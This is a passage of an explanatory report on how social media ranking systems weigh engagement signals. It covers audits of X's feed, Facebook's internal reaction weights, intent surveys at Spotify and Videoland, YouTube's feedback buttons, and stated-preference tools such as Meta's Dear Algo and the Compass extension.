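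X has kept adjusting the system. By early December 2026 a like had risen to 0.708 points, and X had begun to label posts that push people to reply, as Mick found in the latest code. According to X's description, labelled posts get no points for predicted replies, but the final switch for this isn't public, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. Even if it is, it might miss a sincere political post that makes people as angry as deliberate bait does.

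It is also uncertain whether the live system follows the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this. The three audits can't show whether the recent changes worked, because their feeds date from 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 X moved to a new ranking system that uses the same architecture as the chatbot Grok.

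### Whether people wanted the posts

People may want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who puts caring first may want to know about a policy she considers cruel, and may think that arguing against it is the caring thing to do. People can say whether they want to see a particular post, which a questionnaire about their general values can't determine.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied that question with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

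Participants then judged all the tweets in a random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether the tweet was political. If it was, they also said whether the author expressed animosity towards the participant's political opponents or allies. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly half the typical spread among the chronological tweets. They also expressed more partisan animosity, by 0.24 standard deviations. In an earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed animosity, compared with 38%. Readers also had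 a somewhat worse opinion of the other side after reading the algorithm's political tweets.

The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the tweets to leave people happier and calmer, because companies test whether users come back to their feeds.

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so engagement seems to have been a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. For other subjects, the ranking probably helped a little.

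The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they had to consider tweets they might otherwise have scrolled past. They might also have misjudged some authors' emotions, but the researchers got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm influences whom people follow. And since Twitter's score combined ten kinds of predicted engagement, the researchers can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from replies.

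### Accounts that could not reply

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o operate 1,120 new X accounts. They wrote 14 personas, each combining an age, gender, race, education and home town with a political type from a Pew Research Center classification. The demographic details followed the proportions in census data and surveys. GPT-4o ran 80 accounts with each persona as its prompt.

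Twenty of the 80 accounts gave X the persona's own age, gender and location. The other 60, in three groups of 20, each had one of these details changed. The prompt stayed the same, so all 80 accounts followed the same rules of behaviour. Any systematic difference between the groups' feeds should come from how X responded to the changed detail.

Each agent began by choosing accounts to follow from X's suggestions. Between 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, and 28 November, it opened X eight times a day and split its visits equally between the two feeds. For every post, the model reasoned in character and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers told the model to choose an option other than ignoring at least once every five posts. It could not write replies, which limited the agents' effect on real users.

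To measure amplification, the researchers calculated the share of posts of a given kind in each account's two feeds every day. They averaged these shares over days and then over accounts, so that each account counted equally, and computed

amplification = (average share in For You ÷ average share in Following − 1) × 100%

The researchers used a standard classifier for abusive language to identify toxic posts, which made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of For You. That is an amplification of 39.2%, but only one or two extra toxic posts per hundred. Polarising posts, which set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, were more common than toxic posts in both feeds.

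| Kind of post | Share of Following | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

An asterisk marks a result that chance alone could explain.

Only the left-leaning accounts saw a clear increase in toxic posts. Epstein and colleagues found a similar party gap, but these accounts had never argued with anyone, so a loop that begins with the user's own angry replies evidently can't be the whole explanation.

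The weight on replies may still have contributed. If left-leaning people often reply angrily to toxic posts, the model may predict that a new account with a similar history will do so too. Opening the replies to a post may also have counted as a sign of interest.

Right-leaning posts gained about as much on left-leaning accounts as on right-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tilt in X's recommendations, rather than an attempt to match each user's politics. That would also help explain why the feed suited Democrats' values less well. It is unclear how much of the tilt comes from the ranking, because For You also includes posts from accounts the agents didn't follow.

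Although there were 1,120 accounts, the party comparison depends on only eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones. The accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and GPT-4o may have liked or opened posts that a real person would have ignored. If it did, those actions would have affected the accounts' later feeds.

They matter less for the comparisons of age, gender and location, because the same model ran every group. Changing these details had no reliable effect on average. But when the researchers tested each persona separately, 26 of the 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Further tests confirmed that the effects varied between personas, sometimes in opposite directions, so an auditor who looked only at the averages would have missed them.

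### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues had asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one in the study, so they could work out what a feed based on the answers would contain. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets from the twenty or so available, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan animosity than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

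But nearly all the reduction in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and there were fewer tweets by political opponents. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in the engagement ranking, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. When young adults built news feeds for an imaginary stranger, they kept roughly the same political mix as the engagement ranking. People may be less even-handed when they choose for themselves.

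This drawback might be smaller on a real platform. Participants had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had selected half of them for engagement. They might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without animosity towards political opponents. That greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. The feed still matched stated preferences equally well, since tied tweets had the same stated-preference score.

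A live service could ask people once about their values, since it could not ask them about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that does this with a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scores posts from 0 to 6 on each value, and the system reorders the feed to match the sliders.

The researchers tested it in two studies with 391 participants, according to the project's summary. Participants recognised feeds ranked by a single value 76.1% of the time, but feeds that combined several values 63.4% of the time. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the engagement-based order. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists order each pair of items, was 0.06, meaning that about 53% of pairs stayed in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from random shuffling. People who recognise such a feed may not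 prefer it, and they might tire of posts that always reflect their principles.

Feeds like these could also become echo chambers, which Epstein described to 404 Media as "a very scary and dark reality". Epstein speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views, but acknowledged that this may not be one of the 19 values.

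## Facebook's reaction weights: a problem found by its own staff

Facebook's employees found a fault in their own ranking similar to the one in X's. They had the behaviour logs and could test a change on a random group of users, whereas outsiders could only estimate how much replies contributed to the anger in X's feed. One employee raised the possibility in late 2017, data scientists confirmed it in 2019, and the company stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020. This became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared more than 1,300 internal documents with Congress and the press, as Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Gizmodo's directory of the documents it has published.

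### Points for meaningful interaction

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less, and they kept writing fewer posts of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. One data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams never really worked out the cause, though they came to suspect that professional video contributed.

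In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that News Feed, the main list of posts, would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. His stated reason, quoted in DW's *Zuckerberg to overhaul Facebook news feed* (2018), was that posts from businesses, brands and media were crowding out personal moments. He also cited research that passive watching was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and expected people to spend less time on the site. The stated motive is compatible with the commercial one. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

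The new metric gave points to each interaction. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz takes the point scale from an internal note of December 2017.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP for an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. So a significant comment addressed to a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was a compliment or an insult. The feed favoured posts that would produce the most points.

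The emoji weight was slightly older than the metric. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the ranking treated "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as worth five likes each. Choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping "like", so engineers took it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Posts that drew many reactions also tended to keep people engaged. Facebook also habitually gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt.

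A person could react for any of these reasons without liking the post. Zuckerberg once publicly told a user that the angry reaction could express dislike. When people used it that way, the ranking system showed them more posts like the ones they disliked.

Facebook had only about a month to do research before choosing the points. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also predicted how many more posts people would write after different kinds of feedback, using experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society criticised the surveys, telling Metz that they did not seem to ask about the content of posts or comments.

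That objection is central because much of this research concerned how feedback affects the author of a post, while a feed has to decide what to show a reader. A comment may encourage the author to post again but reveal little about whether the commenter, or anyone else, wanted to see the post. The researchers didn't follow even their own results closely. Many people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare earned at least five points.

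### What staff, publishers and parties noticed

One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. At first the results looked good to the company. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, but Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that describes an increase in time spent looking at the feed.

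Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. People found posts shared by close connections more meaningful, as the company had hoped, but staff concluded that the drawbacks of the weight given to comments and reshares were greater than this benefit.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments were significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes from the same people. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had an obvious interest in complaining.

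But a Facebook researcher checked this and reported in a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Upsetting news may attract both negative comments and clicks, so this doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks. Even so, a publisher that watched its own numbers would learn to upset people.

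Facebook researchers who visited the European Union wrote in April 2019 that political parties there blamed Facebook's 2018 algorithm change for making politics worse, and that Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Politicians have reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so these accounts are stronger evidence that parties posted negative content than that the algorithm caused them to. Still, the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

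The most direct evidence on emoji came from data scientists who compared reactions across kinds of post in 2019. Angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, low-quality news, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. "Wow" and "haha" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. An employee noted in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on a post that wasn't meant to be funny.

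Reason (2021) criticised the press coverage, pointing out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it about 25 times as often. The numbers are right. In a typical week people clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Facebook had set out to reward strong feeling in general, and headlines about anger obscured this.

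The ranking compares individual posts, so a reaction that is rare across the whole site can still matter a great deal if it is concentrated on the worst posts, as the data scientists had found anger was. Suppose a recipe gets 1,000 likes, and a false story about vaccines gets 250 likes and 200 angry reactions. If a like counts for one point and an angry reaction for five, the false story scores 250 + 1,000 = 1,250 and beats the recipe's 1,000. If anger counts for nothing, the false story scores 250.

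### From five points to zero

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Also 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | Also 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Also 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" rises to 2 |

The first two cuts applied to all the reactions equally, so anger still counted as much as love. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, although Merrill and Oremus could not establish from the documents where the company used it or what effect it had. In July employees began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. The change was technically simple, much more so than teaching a system to recognise toxic comments, but at the last minute managers dropped the plan to apply it worldwide.

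Further research seems to have prompted the company to act in 2020. It showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Like much of the research behind the original points, it concerned the people who wrote the posts. By the metric's own logic, angry reactions had never been feedback that people found meaningful to receive.

After Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. That is probably right for this one weight, but they don't give figures for the size of the improvement. Facebook also made other changes in the same overhaul, such as raising the value of "love" and no longer counting single-character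 comments, so the cut to anger may not explain all of the improvement.

### Deciding to act

Facebook's data scientists found the fault fairly quickly, but correcting it required approval from people who had other interests to protect. More than a year passed between the 2019 findings and the final cut to the reaction weights.

One obstacle was a reluctance to rank emotions. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won when managers declined to treat the reactions differently. Others pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. This is a serious argument against suppressing angry posts, but it does little to justify promoting them. Counting an angry reaction as four or five likes was as much a judgement about anger as counting it as zero. Public relations also played a part, and in July 2020 the team asked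 the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

Engagement was the larger obstacle when staff tried to address reshares. Internal researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were inordinately common in reshared posts. The ranking boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to Stepanov's memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook's measure of engagement.

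This meant judging corrections to the metric by the metric itself. A fix that works by preventing quarrels will lower a metric based on comment counts, but that drop doesn't show whether users lost anything they valued.

Even when staff had permission to act, they could still fail. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

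Employees looked for remedies that would be easier to approve. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan, proposed a month of testing three ways to slow reshares in countries at risk of violence. Employees preferred this approach to judging individual posts, partly because they thought it was easier to defend. They planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

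### Good or bad for the world

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes surveys in which Facebook also asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts that reached the most people were more likely to be ones users considered bad.

The team trained a model on the answers to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and tried two ways of using it. The stronger version pushed those posts well down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often, and an internal summary called the results good except for that decrease. The weaker version demoted a larger set of posts by a smaller amount. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

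The drop in sessions is hard to interpret. Some people may have visited less because they no longer saw posts they enjoyed. Others may have been opening the app because something in it had made them angry, and for them fewer visits could have been an improvement. Asking the people whose feeds had changed would have helped tell these cases apart. The survey question had limits too, because opponents in a political argument often call each other's posts bad.

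A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The effect could still have been the deciding reason among several, which is how the team's own summary reads.

### What the company says

Facebook disputed the reporting in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), which accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and rejected the allegation that the company ignores its own research. Facebook did eventually act on its researchers' findings about the anger weight, which partly supports Clegg, but it left a finding unused for more than a year.

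Facebook's memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defends the 2018 change as the product of research on well-being. It argues that Facebook can't be the main cause of political polarisation, because polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where people use social media heavily. That reasonably answers a claim about whole societies, but the employees had claimed only that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. The memo partly concedes this by saying that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also puts hate speech at about 0.05% of what people see, but that figure leaves out posts that enrage readers without being hate speech.

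In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Outsiders have since tried to measure how the feed treats news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by 21 other pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's. Changes aimed at news should not have affected those pages. The comparison can show a drop in visibility, but not how much weight Facebook gives any one reaction.

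Facebook did not publish its weights, saying that people with bad intentions could use them as a playbook, so the public depends on Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, for information about them. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said in October 2021 that the weight on anger was still zero, and that MSI was still meant to favour posts that start conversations between family and friends. Another company statement that month described the formula as "continually updated", so the weight on anger may change.

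## Asking users what they want: Spotify, YouTube and Dear Algo

When Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, the change applied to every angry reaction. Some actions have no single right weight, because they can be a good sign on one visit and a bad sign on another, depending on why the person opened the app. The logs don't record that reason. Spotify asked people for it in a survey, YouTube gives them buttons for rejecting recommendations, and Meta now lets users of its social network Threads type what they want to see.

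### Eight reasons to open Spotify

Spotify's home screen shows rows of playlists, artists and albums. Some rows are for discovering music and others for returning to something the listener played recently. In *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, Lalmas and Mehrotra (2021) describe a study of these rows that they published with three colleagues in 2019. They give scrolling as an example of an ambiguous action. A listener who wants music immediately and scrolls past many rows is failing to find it, while a listener who came to browse may enjoy scrolling just as far.

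Nobody had a list of the reasons people came to the home screen, so the researchers interviewed 12 users face to face and then ran a survey in the iPhone app. The survey appeared when someone returned to the home screen from another page, and asked how satisfied they were and what they had come for. People could also write in their own reasons, and the researchers ran a clustering algorithm on these answers to find intents that the interviews had missed.

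They ended up with eight intents. Some people wanted to get quickly to their saved music, find a particular item, or play something in the background. Others wanted to find new music to hear now, find new music to save for later, match music to a mood or activity, or explore an artist or album in more depth. The eighth covered people who were on the home screen only because the app had opened there.

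The researchers then tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. The simplest model of this kind is a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + Σ (coefficient of signal × amount of signal)

Here p is the probability that the person is satisfied, log is the natural logarithm, and a signal is anything recorded about the visit, such as the amount of scrolling.

An invented example shows why one equation for everybody can fail. Suppose the baseline log-odds of satisfaction are zero, and each screen of scrolling subtracts 0.5 for people fetching saved music and adds 0.5 for people browsing. After four screens, the probability of satisfaction is 12% for someone fetching and 88% for someone browsing. A single model fitted to equal numbers of both would give scrolling a coefficient of about zero and predict 50% for everyone. Adding intent as an extra term wouldn't help, because it would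 change the baseline for each intent but keep the same scrolling coefficient for both.

With real data (200,000 answers from 116,000 users), a single model did little better than chance even when it included intent as a term, and worse when it didn't. Separate models for each intent did much better. For people fetching saved music, the most informative signals were dwell time and how long they took to find something to play. Neither signal was informative for people who wanted background music. For people exploring an artist, saving or downloading tracks mattered more.

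Separate models need plenty of answers for every intent. The researchers therefore built a multilevel model as well, which lets the intents differ but uses data from the common ones to improve its estimates for the rare ones. It was over 20% more accurate than the single model. It was also 4% to 14% more accurate than the separate models for seven of the eight intents, and about as accurate for the other.

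All these models got the user's intent from a survey the user had just answered, but ordinary visits don't include one. *IntentRec* (2024) describes a Netflix model that predicts the intent of a session from behaviour instead. It outperformed earlier predictors on Netflix data, but it infers intent from the same behaviour that the intent is supposed to help interpret. A system can also allow for uncertainty by serving several possible intents on one page. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports a test of such a system on YouTube. It starts with a probability for each intent and fills the page one position at a time, revising the probabilities as it goes.

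### The same survey in video streaming

*Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023) repeated the Spotify study at Videoland, a Dutch streaming service with just over a million users. For two months from November 2021, a random fifth of people who logged in on a desktop browser got a survey after seven seconds on the home page. It asked them to choose a smiley face to show how happy they were with the page, and to say why they were using it.

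The researchers worked with Videoland's user experience specialists to define eight new intents. They divided these into decisive intents, such as continuing a series or finding a particular title, and explorative ones, such as looking for something new. Spotify's survey had allowed only one intent per session, but Videoland's users could choose several and chose 2.18 on average, so assigning each visit a single intent probably oversimplifies what people are doing.

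Intent was again related to behaviour, but in a different way. Spotify listeners who wanted to explore an artist played more music and did little else. Videoland viewers who wanted something new watched trailers and clicked around the site, presumably because they couldn't sample ten films in an evening as they could ten songs. The number of plays is therefore a roughly accurate measure of successful exploration at Spotify, but not at Videoland.

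The gain in prediction was much smaller than at Spotify.

| What the model predicted | Accuracy without intent | Accuracy with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4 or 5 | 81% | 81% |
| Rating of 5 | 46% | 47% |
| Rating of 1 | 87% | 92% |

Bénédict and colleagues conclude that intent matters at least for dissatisfied users, but even this is less certain than the table suggests. Judging by their other figures, only about 6% of people gave the lowest rating, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 94% of the time. Adding intent to the model reduced false alarms, but it also reduced the share of dissatisfied users the model found from 26% to 20%. A more flexible model improved slightly on both measures, though its scores varied a lot between parts of the data.

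The weaker result doesn't necessarily mean that intent matters less for video. Bénédict and colleagues had only 2,632 complete answers. The Spotify researchers had also balanced their data by artificially enlarging the small group of dissatisfied users, which the replication did not do. Timing may also have contributed, because Spotify surveyed people mid-session, whereas many Videoland users must have rated the home page before doing most of the things the model used to predict their rating.

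### Rejecting recommendations on YouTube

Pressing a button takes less effort than answering a survey, and it lets people object to a recommendation as soon as they see it. YouTube viewers can dislike a video, mark it "not interested", tell the service not to recommend the channel, or remove the video from their watch history. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested all four with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

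Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an experiment in which volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to five groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, and in the comparison group it sent nothing. The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants then judged about 40,000 of these pairs, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

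The share of bad recommendations that a button prevented is

1 − (rate in the button's group ÷ rate in the comparison group)

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

Mozilla published the shares prevented, which it calculated before rounding. The rates come from Tubefilter (2022) and are percentages of pairs, although Tubefilter mistook them for percentages of participants. The pairs were unusual because the researchers had used an early version of a similarity model to choose which ones the assistants should judge. Across all recommendations in the comparison group, only about 2.3% resembled a video that the person had rejected. If the best button also prevented 43% of those,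 it would remove about one similar video from every hundred recommendations.

YouTube said Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons. In a statement reported by 9to5Google, it said its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers. The tools apply to a single video or channel, as YouTube pointed out in TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. The worry about echo chambers has some support, since users saw fewer tweets from political opponents when tweets were ranked by what people said they wanted.

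The objection is strongest for the dislike button. Every participant pressed "Stop Recommending", but in one group YouTube received only a dislike, which can equally mean that the viewer liked the subject but thought the video was badly made. Mozilla itself noticed that the two most effective kinds of feedback are those people might take as instructions, while the two weakest look more like opinions. The weak effect of "Not interested" is harder to defend, because a viewer who rejects a countdown of horror film endings could reasonably expect to see fewer horror countdowns.

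YouTube did fairly well by its own narrower standard. In the comparison group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, and "don't recommend channel" cut this to 0.1%. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some viewers who still got these recommendations had gone back to the channel through a search, though it doubted this explained every case.

The assistants judged whether two videos were alike, not whether the participant minded seeing the second one. Researchers can get round this by simulating users. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch many videos on an assigned topic, so the researchers knew exactly which interest they had given each account. But automated accounts can't be annoyed by a recommendation, and real people's interests overlap more.

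Mozilla's volunteers were not a representative sample of YouTube's users, and people who install an extension called RegretsReporter may be unusually unhappy with their recommendations. This doesn't bias the comparison between buttons, because volunteers were assigned to them at random, although the buttons might work differently for other people. It is a bigger problem for Mozilla's survey of users' opinions. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of the people surveyed felt that the controls had no effect, which the experiment shows is too pessimistic.

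### What YouTube asks now

YouTube still has the same buttons. It lists dislikes and "not interested" among the signals that help it decide what to avoid, and treats "don't recommend channel" as a sign that the person probably didn't enjoy the channel. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* says only that feedback from the buttons "may be used" to tune recommendations. Users can also clear this feedback.

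YouTube also surveys viewers about videos they have watched. It has described a measure called valued watchtime, which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. Since most views aren't rated, YouTube has trained a model on the survey answers to predict the missing ratings. This approach should identify some videos that people watch to the end and regret, although a rating given just after a video may miss regret that comes later.

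The wording of a survey determines which kind of want it measures. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues wanted a better predictor of future visits than immediate satisfaction, so they developed a question about whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content. A viewer could truthfully say yes about videos she wishes she could stop watching. Although she would be stating an intention, her answer would help the company predict her habits rather than learn what she endorses.

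YouTube has also begun testing a custom feed, available in English in the United States. The user types a request, such as guided meditations under ten minutes for unwinding after work, and gets a separate feed next to the ordinary one on the Home tab. YouTube's help page lists a limit of one custom feed at a time, but Social Media Today reports a later update that allows up to eight. A separate feed suits someone who wants different things at different times of day, because one ranking doesn't have to serve every purpose.

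### From a request to a feed

Dear Algo puts the results of a request into the main feed on Threads. A user might ask for more NBA news, less politics, or posts that will make them laugh. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026) explain in *Dear Algo* how the system turns these requests into something a recommender can use.

Their example is a request for more women's basketball analysis but fewer score spoilers. A language model breaks this into two things to include, women's basketball and analysis, and one to exclude, spoilers. The system then matches each phrase to a fixed vocabulary of labels that it uses for posts, because a recommender can't search for a label that doesn't exist. Finally it combines the labels into a plan:

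AND(women's basketball, analysis, NOT score spoilers)

The system uses the plan to fetch posts, and may have another language model check and reorder a few of them. The remaining posts then enter the ordinary ranking process as candidates. The service can store the plan and apply it to new posts without interpreting the request again.

The example also shows how a request's meaning can change when the system turns it into a plan. The user asked for fewer spoilers, but the plan excludes every post with that label. A person who asked for "less politics" and got none might miss an election result. Wang and colleagues recognise a related risk that suppressing one kind of content may also suppress other posts, and say that negative requests need their own audits.

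To find out whether posts matched the requests, the researchers relied mainly on a language model that labelled each post relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. To check those labels, they drew 300 pairs from 48,876 pairs of a public request and a post, deliberately including many that the model had labelled partly relevant or irrelevant. Three people who couldn't see the model's label rated each pair. All three agreed on only 118 pairs, so another rater settled most of the rest, and the researchers dropped four pairs for lack of evidence.

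The model had labelled 89 of the remaining pairs relevant. In the final human review, 84 of them (94.4%) were judged relevant and the other five partly relevant. That is a good result for a system designed to avoid showing the wrong posts, but weighting the sample to match all 48,876 pairs suggests that the judge misses about a quarter of the posts that people consider relevant.

The human ratings are the weak point. Any two raters gave the same label only 67.7% of the time, and their weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.25. When Wang and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for strict and lenient raters, the estimate fell from 94.4% to 88.0%. The raters were also not asked to judge on behalf of the person who had made the request. They could tell whether a post was about women's basketball, but not whether it was the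 analysis she had hoped for.

Other tests relied on the automated judge. In one, the full system filled an average of 7.73 of 20 places with posts the judge scored highly, compared with 6.61 for a version that handled the labels more simply. In another, the researchers randomly divided the candidates for each request between the ordinary route and one with the extra language-model check. Of the posts the judge had labelled, 4.78% were irrelevant on the ordinary route and 2.80% on the route with the check. But the route with the check supplied far fewer posts, and many had no label, so the researchers could not rule out that the check increased the share of irrelevant posts.

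People used Threads more after making a request. The number of hours in which they opened the app was 6.4% higher in the week after a public request than in the week before, and 8.6% higher after a private one. There was no comparison group, so the requests may not have caused the increase. People may make them when they are already becoming more interested in Threads. Even if the requests did cause it, the increase would only show more engagement, and stated requests were supposed to be a better measure of what people want than engagement.

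Wang and colleagues say they have not shown that carrying a request into the feed better fulfils what people want. They propose testing this by randomly switching stored plans on or off, with fulfilment as the main outcome and app use as a secondary one. They also say that the check with human raters covered only public requests, so it can't show how well the judge handles private ones.

### Reminding people of what they asked for

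Services that let people state their preferences usually rely on them to remember to do so. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that this is why such controls get little use. People on a fast-moving feed rarely stop to work out what is wrong with it, and their continued scrolling pulls the recommendations back towards whatever holds their attention.

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users can ask to see more of something or to avoid it, and Compass asks clarifying questions as they browse. If someone wants more science facts and a video about human culture comes up, Compass might ask whether that counts. It also suggests preferences. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may offer to avoid video game clips in future.

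Once Compass has a user's stated preference, it adds and removes videos in the feed directly. It also simulates the behaviour of someone with that preference, so that YouTube's own algorithm will learn from it. Shirali's model showed how much effort people may need to train a recommender by refusing what they don't want, and Compass does much of that work for them. It is an odd remedy, though, because it conveys a stated preference to YouTube by producing false evidence of a revealed preference.

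Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Some used the full system, and others used a version in which they had to update their preferences and start the simulation themselves.

| | Full system | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
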